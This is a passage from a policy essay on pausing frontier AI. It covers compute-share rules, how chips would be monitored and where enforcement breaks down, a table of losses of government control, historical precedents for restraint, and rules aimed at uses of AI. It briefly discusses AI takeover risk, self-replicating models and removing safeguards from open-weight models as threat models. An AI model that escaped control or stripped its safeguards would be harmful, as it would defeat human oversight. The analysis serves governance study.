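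1. Companies must stop improving their frontier models for a time. The government could enforce this by requiring them to spend all their compute on inference for outside customers.
2. Companies must spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and, for example, 25% on safety research, which leaves 5% for making models more capable.
3. Companies may use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to help with AI research.
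4. Companies must keep the risk of human extinction or a comparable disaster below a ceiling, for example 1% a month, as judged by outside assessors.

Under the second option, a regulator would struggle to tell safety research from work on more capable models, since much research is both. The Project would therefore make companies publish the code and results of their safety work, with limited exceptions. A company that used the share of its compute meant for safety to improve its models would pay for the work and give the results to its competitors.

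The third option resembles the wait Amodei asked Congress to require, but is three to four and a half times as long. It would slow progress most if AI systems were dramatically speeding up research and would have little downside if they weren't, so people on either side of that question could accept it.

The Project prefers the fourth option in principle because it rewards companies for being safe, however fast they move. The 1% ceiling comes from an example with illustrative numbers. In it, assessors put the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75% if companies go at full speed, and at around 40% with the rule in place and the United States still ahead of China. Three companies that each ran a 1% risk every month would reach a combined risk of 40% in about 17 months. Nobody can reliably measure such risks, and the Project accepts that companies would press the assessors for favourable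 judgements.

Auditors with the same access as employees, backed by whistleblower protection, might be enough for most of these rules. The rules would not restrain China. The Project estimates that Chinese developers are four to eight months behind but would need about a year to catch up if American developers stopped, because they would have less to learn from. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in which a follower gains less from the leader as the gap closes.

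Without preparation, an international version would be much more expensive. The Project thinks each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while, because nobody could quickly confirm what the chips were doing. It also worries that chips would pile up during a long agreement and allow a very rapid burst of training if the agreement collapsed. Inference-only chips would reduce that danger.

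### The size at which enforcement breaks down

Koopmanschap and Barten divide the enforcement of an agreement into monitoring known chips, tracking new ones, and finding hidden ones. They expect the first two to remain workable even if dangerous training comes to need far fewer chips. At a known data centre, inspectors can install cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun samples of the declared work to check the results. If doubts remain, they can cut the power to the whole building. New chips come from so few factories that governments could track them all, or halt production.

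The main difficulty in controlling chips is finding hidden ones. Satellites reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. Using public sources, Epoch AI located 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Hundreds of thousands of the rest, and perhaps millions, have no known owner. Governments would find more, because they have investigative powers and Epoch AI looked only for large sites.

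*Is a pause enforceable?*, a post announcing the paper, concludes that a pause seems enforceable as long as a dangerous training run needs more than about 10,000 H100s or their equivalent. That threshold might have to be higher if someone were actively hiding the chips. Scher and colleagues similarly think 100,000 chips are easy to find, 10,000 probably easy, 1,000 uncertain, and fewer than 100 quite difficult. But they expect police, sales records and mandatory reporting to uncover much smaller groups of chips where the government cooperates, so the limit of 10,000 matters most when the government itself is cheating.

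Whether 10,000 chips is low enough depends on what the agreement forbids. Satellites alone could not enforce the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, because 10,000 H100s would pass it in about 28 hours. But if training Astra took 100,000 chips four to six months, training another with 10,000 of the same chips would take 40 to 60 months.

That tenfold margin would shrink as methods improved. By the decay formula, it would be gone in seven months to two years at the published rates of progress. Over a ten-year pause, even the slowest of those rates, threefold a year, would cut the requirement by a factor of 59,000, so a run that once took 100,000 chips would take two. Progress would probably slow during a pause, so the full reduction is unlikely. Eichengreen and colleagues say their estimate of a decade or more depends on how fast training becomes more efficient. Barnett thinks governments would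 need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

Gan's model gives a second reason agreements weaken. As the world's compute grows during a pause, a country that secretly breaks the agreement can reach the old frontier sooner, which leaves the others less time to respond. In one worked example, cooperation remains worthwhile for 18.9 months. That figure depends on the example's assumptions, but the mechanism is plausible. A pause that stopped the production of training-capable chips would slow this process.

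### Which losses of control are reversible

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and judges how hard each would be to reverse:

| Reversible | Difficult to reverse | Almost impossible to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Somebody defeats the monitoring of chips | Governments lose track of existing chips | Training methods keep improving |
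| AI companies gain too much political influence | Governments lose track of new chips | A new approach needs far less compute, or more inference makes models dangerous |
| States refuse international inspection | Training across many separate sites becomes practical | Somebody trains a catastrophically dangerous model |
| Nobody is willing to punish violations | Restrictions on research fail | Somebody releases such a model |
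| | Society comes to depend on AI | Somebody releases a model that can survive and spread without human help |
| | Geopolitical changes make agreement harder | |

Three of the four reversible items are political, and all five in the last column are technical. If this classification is right, people who call restraint infeasible because governments won't agree are relying on an obstacle that could disappear, and the permanent obstacles can still be partly avoided. Barnett's main example of political change is the START treaties, in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

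The classification is one researcher's judgement, however, and it may be too optimistic to call states' refusal of inspection "reversible". Fear of inspection blocked limits on anti-satellite weapons for more than a decade. But lost chips may be less of a problem than the table suggests, because old chips eventually fail or become uneconomic to run, though this helps only if governments are tracking the new ones.

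Barnett recommends that governments keep the chip supply chain concentrated and steer small buyers towards renting computing power in large data centres instead of owning chips. These steps would keep a halt possible without imposing one, and would also suit the companies that own the data centres.

### Chips are not quite like uranium

Hendrycks and his co-authors compare AI chips to uranium. The two are alike in supply, since both come from a small number of large plants that inspectors can watch. But uranium has few uses, while a data centre may serve banks, hospitals and the army on the same day, so the comparison works badly for use. Scher and colleagues concede that AI chips cannot be clearly separated from other advanced chips.

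Training also doesn't use up chips, whereas a bomb uses up its uranium. Someone who hides enough uranium for one bomb can make only one, but someone who trains a dangerous model can copy it, run it on a few chips, and use the original chips to train another. A small failure of control could therefore do more damage with chips than with uranium.

The best reply is that a limit on training doesn't require anyone to sort chips by purpose. The rule can apply to the size of a training run, whatever the model is for, and a hospital that uses an existing model to read X-rays would fall far below the limit. Inference-only chips go further because they differ physically from chips that can train models, much as ordinary reactor fuel, which is too dilute for a bomb, differs from weapons-grade uranium. A country with the right plant can enrich reactor fuel further, but nobody can rewrite weights built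 into a chip's circuits.

Exceptions to a size limit bring back the problem of purpose. If a laboratory wants to train a very large model for medical research, the treaty's technical body has to decide whether that model would also be good at something dangerous. The more exceptions it grants, the more often it has to make the judgement that the limit was supposed to avoid.

The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* raises another objection to the nuclear comparison. It points out that four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force, and attributes most of other countries' restraint to American military protection. Scher and colleagues can't easily dismiss this objection, because they believe that a single superintelligence anywhere would be a catastrophe. The same record is much more encouraging for someone who only wants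 to delay the spread of a dangerous technology.

### Secrets, surveillance and power

Inspections under the draft treaty would expose many secrets, because inspectors could examine all the code and data for a medium-sized training run. They would have to work under supervision and leave all storage devices behind, but experts could still remember valuable ideas. The problem would be worse at military data centres, where Barnett thinks satellite images, power use and supply records might partly replace inspections.

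Better technology could let a data centre prove what it was doing without revealing everything. *Beyond Training* (2026) examines one method, in which a protected part of a chip produces a signed record of what it ran. Cloud companies already have suitable hardware but haven't offered the feature to people who use models through their services, which the paper calls "a productisation decision, not a research frontier".

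Protection against a hostile state is harder. Scher and colleagues expect robust security mechanisms in chips to take two to five years to develop. Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government on AI risk, expects a disaster to push the American and Chinese leaders towards a deal. But he told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that the technology to confirm that China had stopped does not yet exist. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want governments to speed up its development, although they aren't certain that slowing AI would do more good than harm. This seems sensible, since an unprepared government would have to choose in a crisis between trusting its rival and switching everything off.

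The objection concerns power as well as secrecy, because whoever controls the chips gains power over everyone who needs them. Under the draft treaty, a French company would need written permission from an American and a Chinese inspector for a medium-sized training run. Governments would also keep track of AI researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence itself would probably concentrate power far more, possibly in one to ten people. That is a good answer for someone who expects superintelligence soon, but anyone who doesn't would be accepting the surveillance for very little benefit.

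Domestic rules carry a smaller version of the same risk. The AI Futures Project prefers fixed shares of compute to judgements of risk on this point, because a fixed share applies equally to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish one it dislikes. The June order against Anthropic makes such punishment more than a theoretical worry. Companies could also gain too much. Eichengreen and colleagues warn that a hardwired pause could turn existing developers into "privileged monopolists" unless regulators stopped them from exploiting their position.

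### More ability from the same model

A limit on training matters less if people can make an existing model more capable by running it for longer. Caputo (2025) argued in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume that advances come from bigger pre-training runs, just as companies are turning to reasoning during inference. This objection applies especially to the hardwired pause, because its factories would spend ten years making inference cheaper, so users could let the approved models reason for longer and longer.

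Barnett replies that a dangerous amount of inference might need a large data centre, which inspectors would already be watching. *Beyond Training* adds that chip controls become more important as inference replaces training, because both need chips. Regulators could also approve only models that remained safe when run for a long time, if they had tests good enough to show this.

These replies work best for abilities that need enormous amounts of inference. If a model is dangerous even on a few chips, inspectors would have to monitor ordinary use by very large numbers of people, and controlling compute would lose most of its advantage over controlling code. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) treats limits on training, post-training and inference as separate powers, and notes that governments would have to concentrate on inference once dangerous systems exist.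 That may already be the case for cyberattacks, since open-weight models are only months behind the closed ones that alarmed governments in 2026. Chip controls could still prevent the training of much more capable models, but they could do little about models that people have already downloaded.

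## Technologies that were restrained, and those that were not

The inevitability thesis is the belief that people always end up building whatever is possible and useful. People who make the generality argument often assume it. If it were true, controlling chips would be wasted effort. Anyone who accepts it hardly needs the five premises, because if nobody has ever held back a valuable technology, there is little reason to expect machine learning to be the first.

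Historians of technology call the wider view technological determinism, and many of them reject it. Thomas Hughes, who studied electric power systems, argued that a society can shape a technology fairly easily when it is new, but less easily once companies, laws and skills have grown up around it. On his account, an established technology can look unstoppable even if it was not inevitable at the start. Discover Magazine's *Is AI Dominance Inevitable?*, by an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston, describes the claim that AI will shape the future "whether you like it or not" as misleading and as the latest version of determinism.

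The claim that "what can be built will be built" might mean always, usually or eventually. One sound counterexample refutes "always". Testing "usually" would require counting both the technologies people held back and the ones they built. No evidence can refute "eventually", because people may still build what they have left alone for a century, but this version of the claim is no obstacle to a government that wants a ten-year delay.

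### Lists of abandoned technologies

The legal scholar Matthijs Maas compiled the longest list, with about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint or abandonment, and said that many needed much more analysis. He used his own judgement to rate how strong the restraint was in each case and how well its lessons would transfer to advanced AI.

*Paths Untaken* (Maas, Verfassungsblog, 2022) sorts examples of technological restraint by their apparent causes. English investors ignored mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had outlawed them. Japan's Tokugawa rulers banned firearms for 250 years. Governments abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they had started or considered. Maas concludes that the record of restraint is imperfect but better than rational self-interest would predict, and often better than people expected at the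 time.

He doesn't think this makes restraint easy for AI. In several of his cases, the developers faced a long development period with an uncertain reward and nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, or a single institution owned the whole project and could cancel it. AI companies can sell each intermediate model, and no single institution owns the field.

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, uses a narrower test. Its researchers look for cases where somebody could have expected to gain substantially from a technology but held back because of harms that would fall on others. They find candidates by brainstorming, asking around and reading, then choose promising ones to study. The three they have investigated are nuclear power, geoengineering, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. AI Impacts' *Incentivized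 technologies not pursued* also lists 11 plausible cases that they haven't investigated, including fracking and airships.

Social norms have restrained geoengineering without a law. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* estimates that geoengineering could bring benefits of $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by limiting global warming, at about a thousandth of the cost. But opposition from climate scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments. For decades researchers wrote little about it, until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006. Within two years the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold. The essay concludes that scientists have the most influence early, and that social norms constrain people most when enforceable rules support them. It also points to a bias among regulators, who are blamed for approving something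 that goes wrong but rarely for blocking something that would have gone well.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) lists technologies that Grace guessed were valuable and that people had pursued far more slowly than they could have because of worries about safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, human cloning and a lot of medical research. For example, American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the bacterium killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

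Grace's list is a reply to the breadth premise. She quotes another AI researcher, Steven Byrnes, who expected attempts to slow AI by regulation to fail because everyone likes research that creates jobs and cures diseases. Medicine does both, and governments routinely slow it down. Grace also thinks the economic incentive to develop a useful technology is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

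### What the lists miss, and what they wrongly include

Maas argues that restraint looks rarer than it is because people remember the weapons that armies used and forget the ones that were never built. A cancelled project may leave little or no public record. Historians may also assume that an abandoned technology would never have worked.

Some technologies cited as examples of restraint would have failed anyway. Maas includes electric cars, which sold as well as petrol cars in the United States in the 1900s, and attributes their decline to buyers who found petrol engines more masculine and better suited to touring. The limited range of early batteries is a simpler explanation. He also lists nuclear-powered aircraft, which governments gave up partly because of their cost. Grace has a similar doubt about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and says that maybe these "just aren't useful".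 Counting technologies that failed because of cost or engineering makes restraint look more common than it is.

AI Impacts' main doubt about its own cases is that it's often unclear who could have profited from the technology. Vaccinating people against covid a month earlier would have saved many thousands of lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. A company needs little restraint to decline something useful but unprofitable.

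Even a perfect list of restrained technologies would not show how common restraint is, because nobody has counted the technologies that people went ahead and built. If half of Maas's 160 candidates were real, those 80 cases would be 8% of 1,000 valuable and feasible technologies, but under 1% of 10,000. The case studies are also thin. *Efficacy of AI Activism*, which looks for precedents for AI protests, relies on "shallow dives" of two to five hours into six cases.

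The lists refute the claim that restraint always fails, but they can't settle whether it usually does. It is more useful to examine what made restraint hold or fail in a few well-documented cases.

### Recombinant DNA, 1974–75

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists make by joining DNA from different organisms. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was preparing an experiment that would put genes from a monkey virus into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The virus caused tumours in hamsters. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned to object, and Berg postponed that part of the work. By 1973 researchers had an enzyme that let them join almost any two pieces of DNA, so caution at one laboratory was no longer enough.

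In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues, several of whom did such experiments themselves, asked scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of work, while the rest of molecular biology continued. One was giving bacteria antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins, if their strains did not already have those traits. The other was linking DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself inside bacteria.

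The halt lasted about seven months. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes how it ended at a conference in Asilomar, California, in February 1975. About 150 molecular biologists attended, about 60 from outside the United States. They agreed that work should resume under safeguards, which included laboratories built to contain microbes and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. Four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. He had signed the call for the moratorium but now wanted it lifted without such detailed restrictions. The next day a committee of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the research, adopted the statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The rules were not substantially relaxed until the end of 1978.

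Berg (2004) says in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that the moratorium was "universally observed", and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* agrees. Berg was not a neutral witness, but the experts were a small community who read each other's papers, so a violator would have found it hard to publish the results.

Conditions for restraint were unusually favourable. The researchers raised the alarm themselves, many depended on public grants, and nobody was yet selling a product. Commercial hopes did exist, since scientists were already excited about using bacteria to make insulin (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). Lawyers at the conference also frightened the participants with talk of liability and of government agencies taking over.

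The halt ended partly because the biologists had to do some of the forbidden experiments to learn whether they were dangerous. According to Berg, scientists have since done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without any documented hazard to public health. He doubts that the same approach would work for later controversies, because they involve economic self-interest and opponents whose positions are already fixed. Both obstacles apply to frontier AI, where companies have invested heavily in the work they would have to stop.

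### Heritable genome editing

The restraint on heritable genome editing has lasted far longer. This editing changes the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm so that later generations inherit the change. No worldwide treaty forbids it. A 1997 European convention prohibits it in countries that have ratified the convention, and since 2015 the US Congress has barred regulators from considering applications for trials. Elsewhere the restraint depends mostly on national laws and professional norms.

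He Jiankui, a Chinese biophysicist, broke the norm by editing the embryos of twin girls with CRISPR, a tool for cutting DNA at a chosen place. After he announced their birth in November 2018, scientists around the world condemned him, and in December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. Grace finds it striking that countries barely pursue human genetic modification, even though it might make them more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to hold back.

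The restriction covers only one use of a tool that researchers can freely use on crops, laboratory animals and adult patients, so they give up little by obeying it. Most couples who carry a serious inherited disease can have their embryos screened instead of edited. A country that wanted cleverer or healthier citizens would wait decades for the benefit, and nobody yet knows how to produce them by editing embryos. So the restriction has never been tested against a safe product that many people wanted to buy. AI Impacts lists the genetic engineering of humans among the cases it has not investigated.

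### Civil nuclear power

Most restrictions on nuclear power came after plants were already selling electricity, and no single rule covered every plant. Californian opponents defeated a planned plant at Bodega Bay in 1964, Italians voted against nuclear power in a referendum in 1987, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its reactors, the last of which shut in 2023. The United States never banned nuclear power, but AI Impacts estimates that safety oversight there raised the cost of building a plant tenfold.

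Stopping construction also stopped the learning that comes with it. Engineers usually find that each doubling of the total built cuts the cost of the next unit by a constant fraction r. If the total grows from Q₀ to Q, the cost falls from c₀ to

c = c₀ × (Q/Q₀)⁻ᵇ, where b = −log₂(1 − r).

If the cost of a technology fell by 20% with each doubling of cumulative production, three doublings would cut it almost in half. The cost of nuclear power fell in this way until about 1970. Regulation and public opposition then raised costs directly and left engineers with fewer plants to learn from. This kept nuclear power expensive, which gave utilities another reason not to build it.

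National restrictions on nuclear power lasted for decades, and private companies obeyed them because nobody can build a reactor in secret. Other countries had not agreed to stop, and France went on building plants while neighbouring Italy gave them up. Much of the public took Chernobyl as proof that all nuclear power should end, though it could equally have been an argument for better reactors, and opponents still cite Fukushima.

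AI Impacts estimates that restraining nuclear power has meant losing up to tens of billions of dollars a year in some countries, along with thousands of lives. But people still had electricity from coal and gas stations, and no company could have charged the public for cleaner air. AI Impacts also considers public support for the current safety regime "gravely mistaken". If that is right, nuclear power is good evidence that societies can restrain a valuable technology, but it also suggests that they may restrain one they should not.

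### Strong encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A key is a string of bits, and each additional bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A computer that tested a million keys a second would try them all in 13 days, but it would need almost 2,300 years for a 56-bit key.

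The US government regulated encryption as a weapon. Until 1983 its munitions list covered all cryptographic products, according to the National Academies. In the early 1990s the State Department generally let companies export commercial products only with 40-bit keys, which intelligence agencies could break. Americans could use encryption of any strength within the country, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

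In 1991 somebody put Pretty Good Privacy, a free program for encrypting email, on the internet. Federal investigators opened a criminal case against Phil Zimmermann, who wrote it, for exporting munitions without a licence, but dropped the case in 1996 without charging him (*Export of cryptography from the United States*). By then people abroad could download the program, and convicting Zimmermann would not have removed it from their computers.

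Companies mostly obeyed the rule but lobbied against it. They argued that foreign customers could buy strong encryption from foreign suppliers, and that making one version for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else was impractical. The government replied that it should not help encryption spread even if others were doing so. From 1996, as a compromise, it let companies export strong products if a third party held a spare key that the police could obtain. Businesses and privacy groups objected to the spare keys, and by 1998 the government had largely given up on them.

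The export rules also met difficulty in the courts. In May 1999 a federal appeals court held that they restricted free speech, because programmers use source code to communicate ideas. Other judges disagreed because they regarded the code mainly as a working device rather than as expression.

In September 1999 the Clinton administration announced that companies could export encryption of any strength, after a technical review, to most private customers outside seven countries it accused of supporting terrorism. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that the industry saw the resulting rules of January 2000 as a victory. Some controls survived, including advance review of products, reports on exports, and licences for sales to foreign governments and armed forces (Bureau of Export Administration, *2001 Foreign Policy Report*, 2001).

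The export controls on encryption were of some use to the government while they lasted. If companies were right that making separate domestic and export versions was impractical, some Americans must have bought weaker products than the law allowed them. The controls probably delayed the everyday use of strong encryption by some years, but they could not keep a known method from people who wanted it.

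### Why encryption escaped

The four cases differ in ways that help explain the results. The entries in this table are rough judgements:

| Case | Breadth of use at the time | Visibility to outsiders | Capable actors | Commercial loss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Narrow, mostly basic research | Low until publication | A small community of specialists | Almost none yet | Held for seven months, then gave way to guidelines |
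| Heritable genome editing | Narrow, fertility medicine | Low until a birth or publication | Many laboratories and clinics | Small so far | Has mostly held, with a famous breach |
| Civil nuclear power | Narrow, mostly electricity | Very high | Governments and large utilities | Billions of dollars a year | Held for decades in some countries, never worldwide |
| Strong encryption | Wide, almost all digital communication | Very low | Anyone who could program or download | Large for American exporters | Mostly abandoned by 2000 |

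Restraint failed where the technology was broadly useful, invisible and available to anyone. It worked in biology even though outsiders could not easily see into laboratories, because biologists depended on grants, reputations and journals, and their colleagues and funders could punish them. An anonymous programmer did not face that threat. Nuclear power was restrained despite a large commercial loss. Four hand-picked cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that no single one of these features decides whether restraint works.

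Like nuclear power, frontier training is visible, and only a few actors can do it. It also has a wide range of uses, as encryption does, and halting it could cause a greater commercial loss than in any case in the table.

### Whether anyone has halted a general-purpose technology

No general-purpose technology is known to have been halted worldwide, though governments have regulated steam, electricity and computers. Maas mentions two cancelled computing projects that come fairly close to such a halt. A Soviet committee ended OGAS, an early plan for a network like the internet, and in the early 1990s the US military's research agency dropped a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think". Other people continued to develop the technology after each project ended.

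The closest example of a long delay is machine learning itself. Maas suggests that early work on neural networks may have been delayed by decades because the available hardware and funding favoured rival approaches to AI. Although nobody chose this delay for safety, it suggests that a lack of suitable chips can hold up a general-purpose technology even when its basic idea is public.

The lack of a successful halt is weaker evidence than it sounds. Economists recognise only a few general-purpose technologies, and hardly anyone has seriously tried to stop one worldwide, so there are few failed attempts on record. The label also creates a selection effect, because a technology earns it by spreading through the economy, and one halted early could never qualify. Recombinant DNA now dominates biological research, and Berg describes its influence on fields as distant as forensics and linguistics.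 Scientists paused part of that research when it was only a few years old, before anyone could have known how widely it would spread.

Halting frontier training would also differ from halting machine learning, because people could keep the models they have. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that people would mainly notice that ChatGPT "wouldn't change quite so often". It points out that Americans regulate everything from new drugs to hairdressing, and that private companies are not allowed to enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful the energy would be.

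Licensing hairdressers shows that governments can set conditions on an activity, which few people doubt. The uranium rule is a better precedent because it restricts the dangerous stage of production while still letting people use the electricity. Another precedent is the physicist Edward Teller's plan for the most extreme version of a nuclear weapon, a ten-gigaton bomb with some 670,000 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, which nobody built. This precedent is weaker for AI because armies had little use for a bomb that size, whereas customers want better AI models.

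### The wheel and the car phone

The best-known argument that general-purpose technology is hard to control is about computers. *The Coming War on General Computation* (Doctorow, 2011), a talk to hackers in Berlin, starts from a rule of thumb that lawmakers use. If someone shows that hands-free phones make driving dangerous, a parliament can ban them from cars, because a car without a phone is still a car. But no parliament would try to stop bank robbers by regulating wheels, even though robbers use them to get away, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers.

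Doctorow argued that a computer is more like a wheel than a car, while lawmakers tend to treat it as a car and each program as a feature that can be removed. A machine that can carry out a few basic operations can run any program, given enough time and memory, and nobody knows how to build one that runs every program "except for some program that we don't like". An "appliance" that only plays music is usually a complete computer with extra software that monitors its owner and blocks everything else. Rice's theorem of 1953 supports part of this argument, since it implies that no automatic test can always correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it will do some forbidden thing.

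Doctorow's evidence came from copyright. Software companies first tried to prevent copying with deliberately defective disks and with plugs that had to be attached to the computer. Honest customers found these a nuisance, while experts removed the protection and passed on copies that anybody could use. Publishers then encrypted films and music, which meant hiding the key on a machine that the customer owned. Because some customers would find the key, governments agreed in 1996 on laws against extracting it or telling others how. Copying still became easier, and the controls became more intrusive. Sony put hidden software on six million music CDs to detect attempts to copy them. Doctorow predicted that every attempt to control personal computers would end in spyware, and every attempt to control the internet in surveillance and censorship.

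Doctorow underestimated how well locked computers would sell. For most of its history the iPhone has run only programs that Apple approved, and hundreds of millions of people have bought one anyway. But Apple's restrictions don't stop anyone from running a forbidden program on another machine, so his main point still holds.

The argument applies most strongly to open-weight models. Anyone who downloads a model can run it on their own machine and remove its safeguards, much as customers removed copy protection. To prevent this, a government would have to monitor ordinary computers, as Doctorow feared. His prediction also partly holds for models that stay on a company's servers, since Anthropic monitors how customers use Fable 5.

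The comparison between a model and a computer is imperfect because a computer can run programs its manufacturer never imagined, while a model's abilities depend on what it learned in training. Developers have filtered dangerous biology knowledge out of small models with little loss of other abilities, which makes a model somewhat more like the car. A model is closer to a computer when users can supply the missing facts in a prompt.

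Frontier training differs much more. EFF-Austin's *Not a war on computing*, a reply to Doctorow from a digital rights group he once helped to direct, observed that heavy processing was already moving from personal machines to company-owned data centres. A rule against very large training runs would apply to the few owners of large data centres and would not require anyone to inspect a laptop. Encryption controls had to stop people from copying a finished program, whereas a halt to training has to stop them from making a new model. Foreign programmers could also write their own encryption without special equipment, but a foreign laboratory would have to obtain 100,000 chips to train a frontier model.

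The legal position may differ too. The American courts that protected encryption treated source code as speech, and might object to a ban on publishing new training methods for the same reason. Running a data centre for five months looks much more like operating a machine than expressing an idea, so a limit on the size of training runs would probably be easier to defend in court than a limit on research.

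Some of the historical restraints worked even though not everyone observed them. The norm against editing embryos survived He Jiankui because his experiment put only a few children at risk, and the world could punish him afterwards. Italy's rejection of nuclear power reduced the danger to Italians even though France kept its reactors. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built, but that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world. If so, restraint as successful as any in the table would not be enough for people who fear that one superintelligent system could kill everyone, although it might satisfy those who want only a few years' delay.

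## Rules on use, and changing what gets built first

The norm against editing embryos forbids one use of CRISPR but not others. Governments could treat machine learning similarly, letting companies develop general models but punishing people who use them for forbidden purposes. They could also try to change the order in which inventions arrive, so that a protection is ready before the danger it addresses. Both approaches let general development continue, but the dangerous abilities would still exist.

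### Banning a purpose instead of a substance

Chlorine disinfects drinking water, and armies have used it to kill people. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with such substances by banning certain purposes. The treaty text, published by its oversight body, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), defines a chemical weapon as any toxic chemical, or any ingredient for one, unless the holder intends it for a permitted purpose and its type and quantity fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, law enforcement, protection against chemical weapons, and military uses that don't depend on the chemical being poisonous.

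Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains that its default is prohibition. The rule also covers poisons nobody has developed yet, whereas a list of banned substances would need an amendment each time a chemist made a new poison.

The quantity condition lets inspectors judge intentions from something they can measure. A laboratory may need a few milligrams of ricin, a poison from castor beans, for medical research, but it would struggle to justify having a drum of it. OPCW's *What is a Chemical Weapon?* calls this the "principle of consistency".

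The convention also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, that members must report on. Schedule 1 contains those with few or no uses except as weapons, such as sulphur mustard and nerve agents. A country may hold at most one tonne of them, and must declare any site that makes more than 100 grams a year. Under the guidelines of the OPCW (2019), a close structural resemblance to a listed poison is a reason to add a chemical. Inspectors use the schedules to decide where to look, but the ban also covers weapons made with unlisted chemicals, such as bombs filled with chlorine.

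Routine inspections are cooperative, according to the OPCW's *To exclude completely the possibility of the use of chemical weapons*. Inspectors visit a plant to check that its declarations are complete and accurate, not to investigate it. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a challenge inspection of any site at very short notice, and the suspected country has no right to refuse. No member requested one in the convention's first 25 years, so there is no evidence of how well such inspections would work. Members must also make the banned activities crimes under their own laws, so that courts can punish individuals and companies.

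*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this system as a model for controlling a technology whose harmful and legitimate uses look alike and whose production is easy to hide. It has 193 member states, according to *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024). The main warning is Syria, which joined in 2013 and gave up a declared stockpile. OPCW investigators later concluded that its air force had dropped chlorine on Syrian towns. The general purpose criterion made the attacks illegal, but inspectors could not keep chlorine out of a country that needed it to clean its water.

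Only part of this carries over to machine learning. A ban on a purpose applies whatever tools the offender uses, so someone who makes a nerve agent with a chatbot's help commits the same crime as someone who uses a textbook. But the quantity test has no good equivalent for a general model. People can use the same copy of the weights to plan a hospital's shifts or an attack, so owning a copy is not evidence of either. The nearest equivalent is a suspicious pattern of use, which a company can look for only while it runs the model on its own servers.

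### Europe regulates both uses and models

The European Union's AI Act has the opposite default, since it permits any use of AI that it does not ban or place conditions on. The banned practices include social scoring, manipulation that causes significant harm, software that infers the emotions of employees or pupils, and face-recognition databases built by indiscriminately scraping pictures from the internet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. It added new bans and postponed the duties on high-risk uses, such as software that sorts job applications.

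| Part of the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Original bans on certain practices | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties on developers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |
| The European Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 |
| Bans on AI-generated intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties on high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 December 2027 |
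| Duties on high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

So in December 2026, the bans and the duties on models are in force, but most of the rules on high-risk uses are not. Developers whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the duties on models.

The Commission's first draft, in 2021, classified AI almost entirely by use. Lawmakers added the duties on general-purpose models during the negotiations, because the developer of such a model can't list everything customers will do with it. Centre for Future Generations' *Double-edged tech* describes a similar problem with older controls on dual-use goods, which work by identifying specific uses. The Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement among 42 countries, exempts software that is "generally available to the public", which fits open-weight models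 well.

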